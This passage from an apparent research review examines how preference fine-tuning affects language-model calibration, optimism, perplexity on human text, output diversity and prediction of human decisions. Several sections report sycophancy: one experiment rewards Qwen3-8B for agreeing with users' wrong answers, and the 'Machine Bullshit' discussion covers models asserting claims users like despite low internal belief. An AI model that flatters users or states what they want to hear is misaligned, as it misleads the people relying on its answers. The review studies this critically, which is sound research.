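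Even successful recalibration may leave confidence scores with little useful information. On a humor-rating task, Platt scaling reduced GPT-5-mini's ECE from 33 points to 3. But its Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), was still 0.235, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would get by always stating 50%. The recalibrated confidences matched the model's accuracy on average but barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The study had no base model for comparison, so it can't show whether fine-tuning caused the problem.

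### Which training stage does the damage

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with instruction tuning, and one with instruction tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This suggests that preference fine-tuning, rather than instruction tuning, caused the miscalibration, at least in this family of models.

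Nakkiran and colleagues' theory predicts the same pattern. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce its average surprisal from 1.00 to 0.97 bits. Training that minimizes surprisal should find such an easy improvement if the model can predict its confidence before it starts to write. When a model reasons at length, it often can't predict its final answer, which would explain the poor calibration on mathematics. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains, but they only partly prove that real training finds these improvements.

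Instruction tuning also minimizes surprisal, but RLHF and DPO do not. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect calibration after preference fine-tuning, though it doesn't rule it out. It doesn't guarantee calibration after instruction tuning either, because a model trained too long on a small set of examples can become overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues explain overconfident image classifiers this way, as their developers often keep training after the surprisal on new images has started to rise.

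Xiao and colleagues describe how overconfidence could spread from preferences to facts. If 70% of raters prefer one reply to another, DPO and RLHF tend to push the model's preference for that reply well above 70%. The model then also puts nearly all its probability on one letter in a multiple-choice exam question, whether or not that answer is correct.

The way benchmarks are scored may add to overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite Kalai and colleagues (2025), who point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Guessing therefore scores better on average than abstaining, even when the guess has only a 10% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing confident errors. If a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 3, a model would gain from answering only when it was more than 75% sure. Zero-penalty scoring explains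 confident guesses in written answers better than it explains inflated letter probabilities, because the multiple-choice tests of calibration don't offer abstention as an option.

### Accuracy gains and the chat format

Greater knowledge can't explain GPT-4's higher confidence after RLHF, because the base and RLHF versions both averaged about 74% on a set of multiple-choice exams. Luo and colleagues provide more direct evidence by separating out the questions on which Llama 3.1's base and post-trained versions choose the same letter. The two versions are necessarily equally accurate on these questions, and their internal processing is similar, but the post-trained version is more confident. On the other questions, fine-tuning has changed the answer as well as its probability, and the two versions' predictions diverge sharply partway through the network.

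Higher accuracy can also make overconfidence look less serious. A model that is right 60% of the time can be overconfident by up to 40 percentage points, but one that is right 90% of the time can be overconfident by at most 10. Apart from this limit, Nakkiran and colleagues found little relation between accuracy and calibration error in overconfident models.

The chat format does affect confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in the same answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when it presents it as the user's. But the format is unlikely to explain why Mistral's DPO version was worse than its instruction-tuned version, since both are chat models.

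### Fine-tuned models with good calibration

Some models are fairly well calibrated after fine-tuning. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4's answers to medical licensing questions were right 93% of the time when it gave them an average probability of 96%. At a similar confidence, GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time. Xiao and colleagues left the official Llama 3.1 8B out of their main tests partly because its calibration was already decent. However, Luo and colleagues measured an ECE of 10.8 points for its post-trained version on MMLU.

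Fine-tuning could improve calibration if the base model is underconfident. Suppose a base model reasons its way to the right answer on 95% of problems, but only 60% of its attempts at each problem agree. If fine-tuning raises agreement to 85% and accuracy stays the same, the gap between them shrinks from 35 points to 10. The same increase in agreement would make a calibrated model overconfident.

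These examples show that a post-trained model can be well calibrated, but not that fine-tuning preserved its calibration. GPT-4's medical results include no comparison with the base model, and in OpenAI's comparison on MMLU, the base model was clearly better calibrated than the post-trained model.

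## Inflated confidence in favored answers

A model can have a low ECE and still be overconfident in the answers people favor, as the example of reassuring medical answers showed. A preference-tuned model might give extra probability to answers that training rewarded, that people like, or that the model itself gave, much as assuming success inflated the agent's estimate of its chance of winning the gamble. This kind of error is optimism, and a model can have it whether or not it is overconfident in general.

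### Separating optimism from overconfidence

Suppose that half of a model's answers are welcome news and half are unwelcome, and that 70% of each half are right. Here are four invented models:

| Model | Confidence in welcome answers | Confidence in unwelcome answers | Average confidence minus accuracy | Extra confidence in welcome answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 |
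| Generally overconfident | 90% | 90% | +20 points | 0 |
| Optimistic | 90% | 50% | 0 | 40 points |
| Overconfident and optimistic | 95% | 75% | +15 points | 20 points |

The last column measures optimism because both kinds of answer are equally accurate here. In real data, people may like an answer partly because it is true, so higher confidence in liked answers could be justified. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the question and answer the same and changing only what makes the answer favored, such as who proposed it.

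### Rewarding agreement with wrong answers

In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Subramanyam Sahoo rewarded Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, for agreeing with users even when they were wrong, a tendency called sycophancy. Each training prompt suggested a wrong answer to a trivia question and asked whether the model agreed. A reply scored 1 for agreeing, −1 for contradicting the user and 0.2 for doing neither, plus up to 0.5 for words such as "certainly" and "definitely." For comparison, Sahoo trained another copy on the correct answers to the same 3,000 questions and left a third copy unchanged.

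All three then answered 1,000 MMLU questions in five subjects. Confidence was the probability of the chosen letter.

| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | ECE (points) | 95% interval for ECE | Gap in the worst bin (points) | ECE after rescaling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 55.6% | 9.7 | 7.5 to 12.6 | 19.9 | 6.0 |
| Trained on correct answers | 53.9% | 9.9 | 8.1 to 13.0 | 21.3 | 3.7 |
| Rewarded for agreeing with wrong answers | 54.9% | 10.3 | 8.2 to 13.5 | 22.3 | 4.2 |

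The sycophantic model had the highest ECE, but only by 0.6 points over the untouched model and 0.5 over the other trained one. If the models were equally calibrated, chance would produce differences at least this large about 40% of the time (p = 0.38 and 0.41), so this is a null result. Sahoo uses "collapse" in the title to describe where the trend might lead.

The rescaling in the last column is more flexible than temperature scaling. It fits 20 parameters and can change which letter gets the highest probability, so it can correct a tendency to overrate one letter. Sahoo fitted it on 200 questions and tested it on the other 800. After rescaling, the sycophantic model had 0.5 points more error than the model trained on correct answers, which Sahoo interprets as a remaining effect of the sycophantic reward. But the untouched model had the most error. When Sahoo varied the number of questions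 used for fitting, the sycophantic model did worse than the other trained model at six of seven sizes and better at the smallest. These comparisons reuse the same questions and training runs, so they add little certainty.

The training may have been too weak. Before training, Qwen3-8B corrected the user in two of three sampled prompts, so it rarely wrote the agreeable replies that would have earned a reward. The paper calls this original model a base model but also credits instruction tuning for its resistance to sycophancy, so it had probably already been through post-training. Sahoo estimates that confirming a difference of 0.6 points would take 5,000 to 10,000 test questions.

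The experiment tests whether rewarding agreement makes a model overconfident in general. Even a large effect would not have shown optimism, because the MMLU questions contained no suggestion from a user. To test for optimism, researchers could add a user's wrong answer to new questions and check whether training increased the **suggestion's** effect on the probability of that answer.

The reward also did little to push the model to change its beliefs. Sahoo took each wrong answer from another question, so one prompt named a misspelled Keanu Reeves as the painter of *The Dance Class*. The scoring checked for the wrong answer or words such as "yes" and "correct," and for words of disagreement. A model could receive the full reward by answering "yes" while its estimate of who painted the picture stayed the same.

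### Answers presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six post-trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families by keeping the answer the same and changing who appeared to have given it. For each MMLU question, they showed the model all four options in turn, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the word "true" when asked whether the answer was correct, a stated percentage, and a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high."

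The table gives the average extra confidence, in percentage points, when the answer appeared as the model's own:

| Questions and models | Probability of "true" | Stated percentage | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, six open models | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU without answer options, six open models | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| Grade-school mathematics, six open models | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), six open models | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
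| MMLU, GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

Presenting an answer as the model's own consistently raises the model's stated confidence in it, but the size of the increase varies a great deal between models. On MMLU, the increase was 35 percentage points for Qwen3 30B and only 1.5 for Llama 3.1 70B.

On MMLU, exactly one option in four is right, so average confidence should be 25% in either format. Depending on the measure, it was between 34% and 61% when the answer came from the user, and between 49% and 79% when it was presented as the model's own. These models therefore resemble the last row of the invented table. They are overconfident in general, and more so about favored answers.

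Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model trusts its own output because it would have answered differently if it had been unsure. That inference would be sensible if the model had chosen the answers, but the researchers wrote them, and three quarters were wrong. A model that predicts conversations well might make a similar mistake. Developers train assistants to be right, so an answer in the assistant's turn is probably right more often than one in a user's message. The extra confidence would then come from a reasonable belief about conversations that doesn't hold in this experiment, not from a preference for the model's own answers.

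The researchers contrast their result with sycophancy, which should make models more confident in the user's answer. But in the percentage test, the user's message only listed the answer below the question, without saying that the user believed it. A user who insists on an answer puts more pressure on the model, so both effects could exist in the same model. The percentage question also differed slightly between formats, asking about "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other.

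The own-answer comparison includes no base models, so it can't show that fine-tuning caused the effect. One could test this by giving a base model the same conversations as transcripts.

### Reward models that favor confident wording

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng and colleagues examined whether the reward causes overconfidence. They took pairs of replies from a standard test for reward models, in which one reply is known to be better, and added a random confidence score to each reply, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). When two copies of the same reply differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the high-scored copy, whether the reply was good or bad. When the better reply had the low score and the worse reply the high one, the reward models chose the worse reply much more often than without scores.

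A reward like this trains a model to state high confidence in everything. By the definition above, this is general overconfidence, because the reward favors confident wording rather than any particular answer.

The effect on trained models is less clear than the bias in the reward. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but their results are mixed. Llama 3 8B's expected calibration error fell in 9 of 12 tests after RLHF. Mistral 7B's rose slightly in 5 of the 6 tests in which the model answered without reasoning first.

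Llama's calibration improved because its accuracy rose. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On grade-school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, Llama's accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9% and its ECE fell from 43.7 to 25.7 points. Its average confidence must then have risen from 98.5% to 99.6%. The same calculation puts average confidence 0.2 to 2.3 points higher after RLHF in all 12 Llama tests. RLHF therefore raised stated confidence only slightly, because the instruction-tuned model's average was already between 86% and 99%.

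### From the typical value toward the ideal

Optimism could also affect quantities. Asked how much television people watch, a model might give a number between the amount they watch and the amount they should watch. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, tested this by asking GPT-4 separately for the average value, the ideal value, and the first number that came to mind on each of 36 topics. For 24 topics, the first number that came to mind was on the ideal side of the average.

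That count is weak evidence, because GPT-4 gave a number near 3 for almost everything, including an average of 3.7 calories a day. The ideal number of lies or drunk drivers is zero, so a small number often falls on the ideal side by accident.

The later version of the work, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025), replaced the third question with a plain one, such as how many hours of television a person watches in a day, and used 500 topics. Of the 444 with usable answers, 304 (68%) fell on the ideal side, where an unbiased model might be expected to score about 50%. The researchers ran the same test on other models, including five base models and their post-trained versions:

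| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54% | 61% |
| Llama 2 13B | 61% | 64% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62% | 69% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61% | 72% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73% | 78% |

Every base model leaned toward the ideal, although for Llama 2 7B the result could be chance (p = 0.07). Post-training increased the lean by 3 to 11 points. Sivaprasad and colleagues conclude that the bias starts in pretraining and that RLHF makes it worse. This fits the research they started from, which shows that the numbers that come to people's minds also mix what is common with what is good. If people write this way, a base model that leans toward the ideal may be predicting their text accurately. But GPT-4's ideals differ from people's, since the size of its shift on a topic did not correlate with the size of the human one (−0.02).

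However, 50% may be the wrong baseline. Suppose nine of ten drivers get no parking tickets in a year and the tenth gets ten. The average is one ticket and the ideal is zero, so a driver picked at random is on the ideal side of the average 90% of the time. Many of the topics, such as lies, parking tickets and computer crashes, probably have similarly lopsided distributions. The researchers averaged ten answers for each topic, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Fine-tuning could also increase the apparent bias just by making the most common value more frequent. The table would then show sharpening rather than a stronger preference.

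Another of their experiments avoids this objection. The researchers invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave GPT-4 the weekly hours of 100 people, drawn from a symmetrical distribution with an average of 45. One version of the prompt called glubbing healthy and gave high grades to people who did more of it, while another gave better grades for fewer hours. When asked for the first number that came to mind, GPT-4 gave higher numbers if more hours were better and lower numbers if fewer were. When asked for the average, it gave answers that didn't differ significantly from the true one in either version.

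Sivaprasad and colleagues also asked a model, in the role of a doctor, how many weeks patients with given symptoms needed before discharge. For 26 of 35 sets of symptoms, its answer was on the ideal side of its own estimate of the average, and the ideal was usually a shorter stay. This is closer to a forecast that leans toward good news, but the prompt asked for a decision, and the researchers compared the answers with the model's own estimates, not with data from real patients. A stricter test would ask a model, before and after fine-tuning, for the probabilities of matched welcome and unwelcome events whose outcomes are known.

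In a summary of the project, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), the researchers say they have only coarsely separated the influence of pretraining from that of RLHF. Prompting models to correct the bias reduced it but didn't remove it.

### A changed belief or a changed statement

When a fine-tuned model sounds too sure, its estimate may have changed, or only its way of reporting the estimate. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues provide a useful comparison, because they measured the calibration of the same six pairs of base and post-trained models in four ways. Here are the average ECEs on MMLU, counting all four options:

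| Measure of confidence | Base models (points) | Post-trained models in chat format (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter | 6 | 22 |
| Probability of "true" | 10 | 29 |
| Stated percentage | 39 | 61 |
| Verbal scale | 34 | 50 |

Post-training increased calibration error by about 16 to 22 points on every measure, including the letter probabilities, so it changed more than what models say about their confidence. Most of the increase in letter-probability error remained when the researchers gave the post-trained models plain text without the chat format. Base models also stated their confidence badly, so fine-tuning can't be the only reason for poor verbal estimates.

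Letter probabilities are still an imperfect measure of belief. Rescaling them with a temperature can sometimes recover the old forecast, so their poor calibration shows only that one output changed. The model may still have the information behind it.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) also compares base and instruction-tuned models, across three model families and three reasoning tests. Tuning made the models more confident without a matching gain in accuracy. Changes in how varied the words in the models' explanations were had no consistent link to changes in confidence or calibration, so a model can become more confident in its answers without explaining them more repetitively.

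Another approach is to check whether a model's stated confidence follows its internal probabilities. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found a weak correlation between the two in base models (0.26) and none in instruction-tuned models (−0.005). But the tuned models' internal and stated confidence were both often near the maximum, and two measures that hardly vary can show little correlation even when they are nearly equal. The result therefore doesn't establish that tuning disconnects what a model says from what it computes.

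*Machine Bullshit* (2025) applies a similar measure to plain claims. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. The paper's Bullshit Index compares the probability $p$ that a model internally gives a statement with its claim $y$, which is 1 if the model says the statement is true and 0 if not:

$$BI = 1 - |\text{corr}(p, y)|.$$

The index is 0 if claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would also score 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs.

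The paper compares the index before and after RLHF. This comparison can detect a change in a model's claims even when its internal probabilities stay the same. In an invented example, a model gives five statements a probability of 90% and five others 10%, and claims that only the first five are true, so its index is 0. After fine-tuning, it has the same probabilities but also asserts three of the unlikely statements because users like them. The correlation drops to 0.5 and the index rises to 0.5.

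Suppose instead that fine-tuning raises the model's internal probability for those three statements to 90%, and the model asserts them for that reason. The index stays at 0, even though the model now holds three more false beliefs if its original estimates were right. A rising index is therefore evidence that the model's statements have diverged from its beliefs, but a stable one doesn't show that the beliefs are still accurate. To check that, researchers would have to compare the internal probabilities with the facts, separately for the statements that users like and the ones they don't.

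## Predicting human-written text after fine-tuning

Calibration tests can miss a loss of predictive ability, so researchers also measure a model's surprisal on human-written text. Li and colleagues did this with nine collections of text and described the risk as a trade-off between a world model and an agent model.

### Perplexity before and after RLHF

Researchers usually report average surprisal as perplexity. If a model's surprisal averages $H$ bits per token, its perplexity is $2^H$. A model that always divides its probability evenly among ten tokens has a perplexity of 10. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A base model and its fine-tuned versions are easy to compare because they split text into the same tokens.

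Li and colleagues compared the base models Llama 2 and OLMo with RLHF models built on them: Llama 2 Chat, Tulu 2 and an RLHF version of OLMo. They tested the models on nine collections of text. Three resembled pretraining data (Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers), two contained news stories and papers published after the models were built, one contained instructions with responses, and three contained conversations with assistants. The RLHF models consistently had higher perplexity than their base models, even on the conversations. RLHF rewards a model for giving replies that score well rather than for accurately predicting what someone else wrote.

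In *BehaviorBox* (2025), perplexity rose by more than 4 from Llama 7B to its chat version, and by nearly 3 from OLMo 7B to a version trained with DPO. The fine-tuned models still predicted some text better than the base models did, such as conversational phrases and fixed expressions like "have a word with."

Newer models show the same loss. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) measured how well models predicted a particular person's next comment in 1,024 Reddit threads. They also measured each model's perplexity on comments it had written. The extra surprisal in the table is calculated from these perplexities.

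| Model | Human comments, base | Human comments, post-trained | Extra surprisal (bits per token) | Own comments, base | Own comments, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 | 23.2 | 0.8 | 19.3 | 6.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 10.7 | 13.4 | 0.3 | 17.2 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 12.9 | 32.2 | 1.3 | 16.5 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 13.3 | 86.0 | 2.7 | 21.2 | 3.3 |

A perfect forecaster of human comments would have the same average perplexity on its own comments as on human ones. Kang and colleagues describe the base models as close to this, but these models have noticeably higher perplexity on their own comments. The post-trained models have lower perplexity on their own comments, with a much larger gap for Qwen3. Post-training worsened prediction less on messages people had sent to chatbots, where Qwen3's perplexity rose only from 3.8 to 6.4.

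In *Information Capacity*, Yuan, Shao and Li (2025) tested models on a mixture of books, web pages, code and papers. They also found that post-training makes models worse at predicting plain text, and that recent models lose more. Their score combines prediction with the amount of computation used, but the base and instruction-following versions of one model, Seed-OSS 36B, use the same amount, so one can convert the difference between their scores back into surprisal. The instruction-following version's surprisal is about 0.59 bits per token higher than the base model's 2.61.

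### Lost knowledge or a changed output

Higher perplexity could mean that fine-tuning erased knowledge about text, or that the knowledge remains in the network but no longer affects the output. To investigate, Li and colleagues trained the base and RLHF models further on text from the collections and measured perplexity again. The RLHF models still did worse, including on conversations. If RLHF had only taught the models to write like an assistant, some further training on news stories should have removed most of the difference.

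This result doesn't prove that the knowledge was gone, because the RLHF models started further behind and might have caught up with more training. Measuring the gap at several points during training would show whether it was still closing. Li and colleagues conclude only that recovering the ability isn't trivial.

A later experiment suggests that fine-tuned models can recover much of their ability to predict human-written text. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) separately trained base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama models on about 39,000 sequences of examples, such as poems in one format or draws from a random process. Before this training, the instruction-tuned models' average surprisal on free text from new datasets was 30% higher than that of the trained base models. Afterwards it was only 5% higher. The ability had therefore either survived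 the earlier fine-tuning or was quick to relearn.

Overconfidence can also raise perplexity without any loss of knowledge. Yuan and colleagues sharpened the probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model by setting its temperature to 0.7, and its average surprisal rose from 2.87 to 3.17 bits. Li and colleagues ruled this out as the full explanation for Llama 2 with a test called the Shannon Game, which counts how many wrong tokens a model ranks above the right one. Sharpening doesn't change this count because it leaves the ranking the same. When the models had to predict the last word of a story passage, RLHF raised the average count from 7.6 to 10.0 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 6.2 to 8.6 for the 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model's first guess was right almost as often as before (66.5% instead of 67.6%), so most of the increase came from passages where its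 first guess was wrong.

### The same phrases in every reply

When RLHF models continue their own text, their most probable next token has an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. But on human-written text, their probabilities are spread about as widely as a base model's, or slightly more widely, so RLHF hasn't made these models confident about all text.

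To find out what makes the replies so predictable, Li and colleagues sampled 100 replies to each of 80 prompts. They excluded improbable tokens when sampling, and did so more strictly for the base models so that both kinds of model used a similar variety of short phrases. The most common ten-token phrase in an RLHF model's replies to a prompt still appeared in 60 of the 100, on average. About a quarter of the replies shared a phrase of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence.

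The researchers then aligned the replies with software that biologists use to compare DNA and protein sequences. They looked for "anchor spans," passages of at least 30 characters that appeared at the same position in at least 20 of the 100 replies. When asked about the differences between Python and JavaScript, an RLHF model produced the same anchor spans in the same order in nearly every reply, with more varied text between them. A base model's replies to a question about gene editing had no anchor spans.

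Li and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict upcoming tokens from the internal state of Llama 2 7B. It predicted tokens one to three positions further ahead more accurately in the RLHF model's writing than in the base model's. They see this as a sign that the RLHF model thinks ahead, but note that its text is easier to predict in any case.

### Whether acting requires predictability

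Li and colleagues argue that this loss may be unavoidable. A prompt leaves most of a reply open, and a base model draws each token from a wide range of possibilities. If each token had a 1% chance of taking the reply off course, only about 13% of 200-token replies would stay on course. To plan a long reply, a model must be able to predict what it will write later, so it has to keep its own uncertainty low, whereas a world model has to represent the full uncertainty of human text. A network of limited size must therefore lose some of one ability to gain the other.

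The argument explains why a single reply should be predictable once it has started, but not why 100 replies should follow the same outline. A model could sample one of 20 outlines in its first sentence and then keep to it, and each reply would be just as coherent. Such a model would have many plausible next tokens at the start of a reply and few later on.

Researchers can check this with the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) defines it as the exponential of a model's average entropy per token. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning concentrates probability sharply near the beginning of a text, and that step-by-step reasoning extends the effect to later positions. So fine-tuned models lose variety near the start of a text, where having several possible outlines would harm planning least.

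Predicting one's own text also doesn't require predicting other people's text badly. Suppose $A$ is the distribution of a good agent's replies and $B$ is an accurate forecast of human text. A model that mixes them equally gives any text $y$ the probability

$$M(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}A(y) + \tfrac{1}{2}B(y) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}B(y).$$

Its surprisal on a whole human text is therefore at most 1 bit higher than the forecaster's. For a text of 1,000 tokens, that is at most 0.001 bits per token, while Seed-OSS lost 0.59 bits per token. When the model has to write a reply, it can recognize this from the chat markers and use $A$ alone. The trade-off therefore doesn't follow from probability theory. It could still arise if networks are too small to store both distributions well, which is why Li and colleagues limit their claim to models of fixed capacity. The retraining by Sorensen and colleagues doesn't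 settle whether this happens, because the models that regained the ability to match distributions were generally worse than instruction-tuned models on standard benchmarks.

Some tasks require an agent to be unpredictable. In rock paper scissors, a player who always chooses rock will lose to anyone who notices. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had versions of Llama 3.1 play this game and a form of hide and seek. Their opponent was a program that had access to each model's probabilities and countered its most likely move. Each model's score is the percentage of rounds it won minus the percentage it lost.

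| Llama 3.1 70B | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player, for comparison | 0 | 71 |
| Base model | −15 | 51 |
| Instruction tuning | −21 | 6 |
| Instruction tuning and DPO | −34 | −30 |
| Instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning | −34 | −34 |
| Meta's own post-training | −50 | −38 |

The base model did better here because it was harder to predict. The fine-tuned models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. The base model did not show this pattern consistently.

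### Random choices and variety

West and Potts also asked the models for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers from each. The base models came closest to choosing all numbers equally often, though they slightly favored 7. Fine-tuning made this preference much stronger, and Meta's post-trained models answered 7 most of the time. A rater has no reason to object to a single 7, because the bias is only visible across many answers.

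When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, the base models most often produced three repeats, as a truly random process would, while the fine-tuned models most often produced none. People also repeat numbers too rarely when they try to produce random sequences.

A small test of four-line poems links the loss of variety to raters' preferences. The 70-billion-parameter base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics but never the most pleasant. Raters' overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but not with originality (−0.08).

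Base models are not always more useful when a task calls for variety. Sorensen and colleagues made 22 tasks with many correct answers and drew 100 answers to each. Given only a description of the task, base models averaged 5.8 different correct answers and instruction-tuned models averaged 11.7. The base models did worse because they often failed to follow the description. With three examples added, base models averaged 44.2 and instruction-tuned models 20.7.

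Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of variety through the training stages of Olmo 3 7B, whose developers published the model after each stage. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the share of the base model's variety that remained.

| Version of Olmo 3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
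|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety before any preference training. Its supervised data came from just two other models, while the Instruct version's data came from a wider range of sources. The developers started the Instruct version from the Think version's first stage, so training on the broader data restored some of the lost variety.

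The 93% for RL-Zero is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless. The RL-Zero models may have kept their variety because training changed them little. They solved only 49% to 61% of grade-school math problems on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think version.

Some of the lost variety also consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop in variety remained on a set of programming exercises and 83% remained on a test of following instructions.

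### Chat formats and forgetting

Preferences are only one possible cause of the higher perplexity. A post-trained model is tuned to conversations with special markers, so a bare news article is an unusual input for it. Kang and colleagues prompted the post-trained models to simulate a user but gave the base models only the conversation, so their comparison changes both the prompt and the model. Qwen3 may have done especially badly because it normally generates reasoning before it replies, and so gives a low probability to starting directly with a human comment. If so, most of the extra surprisal should fall on the first few tokens.

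However, prompt format can't fully explain why instruction-tuned models predict human-written text worse than base models. Sorensen and colleagues tested each instruction-tuned model with three prompt formats, two of them in chat style, and kept its best result. The instruction-tuned model still had higher surprisal than the base model in 117 of 144 comparisons on free text, and lower surprisal in only 2.

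Forgetting is harder to rule out. A network uses the same weights to predict novels, computer code and chat replies, so training it on one kind of text can make it worse at the others. This would happen even if the new text were medical notes and the training used no preference data.

Seed-OSS provides some evidence for forgetting. Its developers released one base model trained on data that included instructions and another trained without them. According to Yuan and colleagues' scores, the instructions added only about 0.002 bits per token to the surprisal on ordinary text. A model can therefore learn from instructions and still predict ordinary text almost as well, if it keeps training on ordinary text too. The developers of InstructGPT mixed ordinary text into reinforcement learning for a similar reason. Yuan and colleagues attribute the much larger increase in the finished model to advanced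 reinforcement learning, but that model differs from the base in all of its post-training, so the comparison can't show which stage caused the increase.

In the games, too, no single stage accounts for the losses. In hide and seek, the 70-billion-parameter model lost 45 points from instruction tuning and another 36 from DPO. In rock paper scissors, it lost 6 points from instruction tuning and 13 from DPO.

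*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) provides more direct evidence about rewards by tracking models through reinforcement learning on math problems with checkable answers. The solutions a model wrote before training, including the correct ones, became less and less probable. The reward was correctness rather than human approval, and the text came from a model. Still, the result shows that training on a reward can make a model worse at predicting good text it used to predict well.

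### A comparison that would isolate preferences

Researchers could separate the effect of preferences from forgetting by training three copies of one instruction-tuned model on the same prompts and replies. The first copy would learn from the raters' real choices, the second from the same pairs of replies with the winner chosen at random, and the third from ordinary text prediction on the preferred replies. The researchers would then measure each copy's surprisal on new human text in the same format. They should compare the copies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, since random choices may change a model less. If surprisal rose as much in the second copy as in the first, the preferences themselves would not be the cause.

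The formula for $\pi^*$ also predicts which texts should suffer most. At the optimum, the extra surprisal on a reply $y$, in nats, is

$$\log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi^*(y)} = \log Z - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}.$$

If $\beta = 0.1$ and two human replies to the same prompt differ in reward by 0.1, the less popular reply's surprisal should increase by 1 nat more than the other's. Forgetting could produce a similar pattern because popular replies resemble the training data. The third copy would show how much of the pattern comes from that resemblance.

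Anyone can already measure how Olmo 3's surprisal on new human text changes from one stage to the next, but the coin-toss copy would require new training.

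## Predicting human choices and opinions after fine-tuning

Surprisal on human-written text depends on how well a model predicts both what people say and how they word it. Accepting an offer or ticking a box in a survey involves almost no wording, so these choices are a cleaner test of whether a fine-tuned model can still predict what people do.

Predictions of human choices can be normative, about what a person should do, or descriptive, about what people actually do. Suppose two players are dividing $100, and in the last round one offers the other $10. If the other refuses, both get nothing. The normative prediction, from game theory (the mathematics of strategic decisions), is that the other player will accept, because $10 is more than nothing. A descriptive prediction has to allow for players who refuse because the offer insults them. Preference fine-tuning rewards replies that people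 approve of, so it could push a model's predictions from descriptive toward normative.

### Repeated games

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, looked for this shift in 10,050 human decisions. They compared base models with post-trained models from the same developer, using 120 pairs from 23 model families.

The decisions came from four kinds of multi-round game. In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value each round. In persuasion, a seller recommends products to a buyer over 20 rounds and profits from every sale, even if the product is bad. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller exchange price offers, and either can leave to trade with someone else. Repeated matrix games have a fixed table of payoffs and last ten rounds. One of these is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player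 always gains by betraying the other, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The human players faced language models. Players in the first three games were not told this, and those in the matrix games knew only that it was possible.

For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules, the player's role and the record of the game so far. The prompt ended with an unfinished line, where the next token should be the decision. They took the model's probabilities for the possible decision words, such as "accept" and "reject," and rescaled them to add up to 100%.

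They then correlated these predictions with the players' decisions, coded as 1 or 0, and counted which model in each pair had the higher correlation. They excluded a pair from a game if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the decision words, or if both models' correlations were below 0.3. Base models won 213 of the remaining 235 comparisons. The table gives the base models' wins first:

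| Game | All rounds | First round only | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75–4 | 32–61 | 82–4 |
| Persuasion | 32–4 | 23–30 | 31–8 |
| Negotiation | 25–1 | 33–39 | 56–1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81–13 | – | – |

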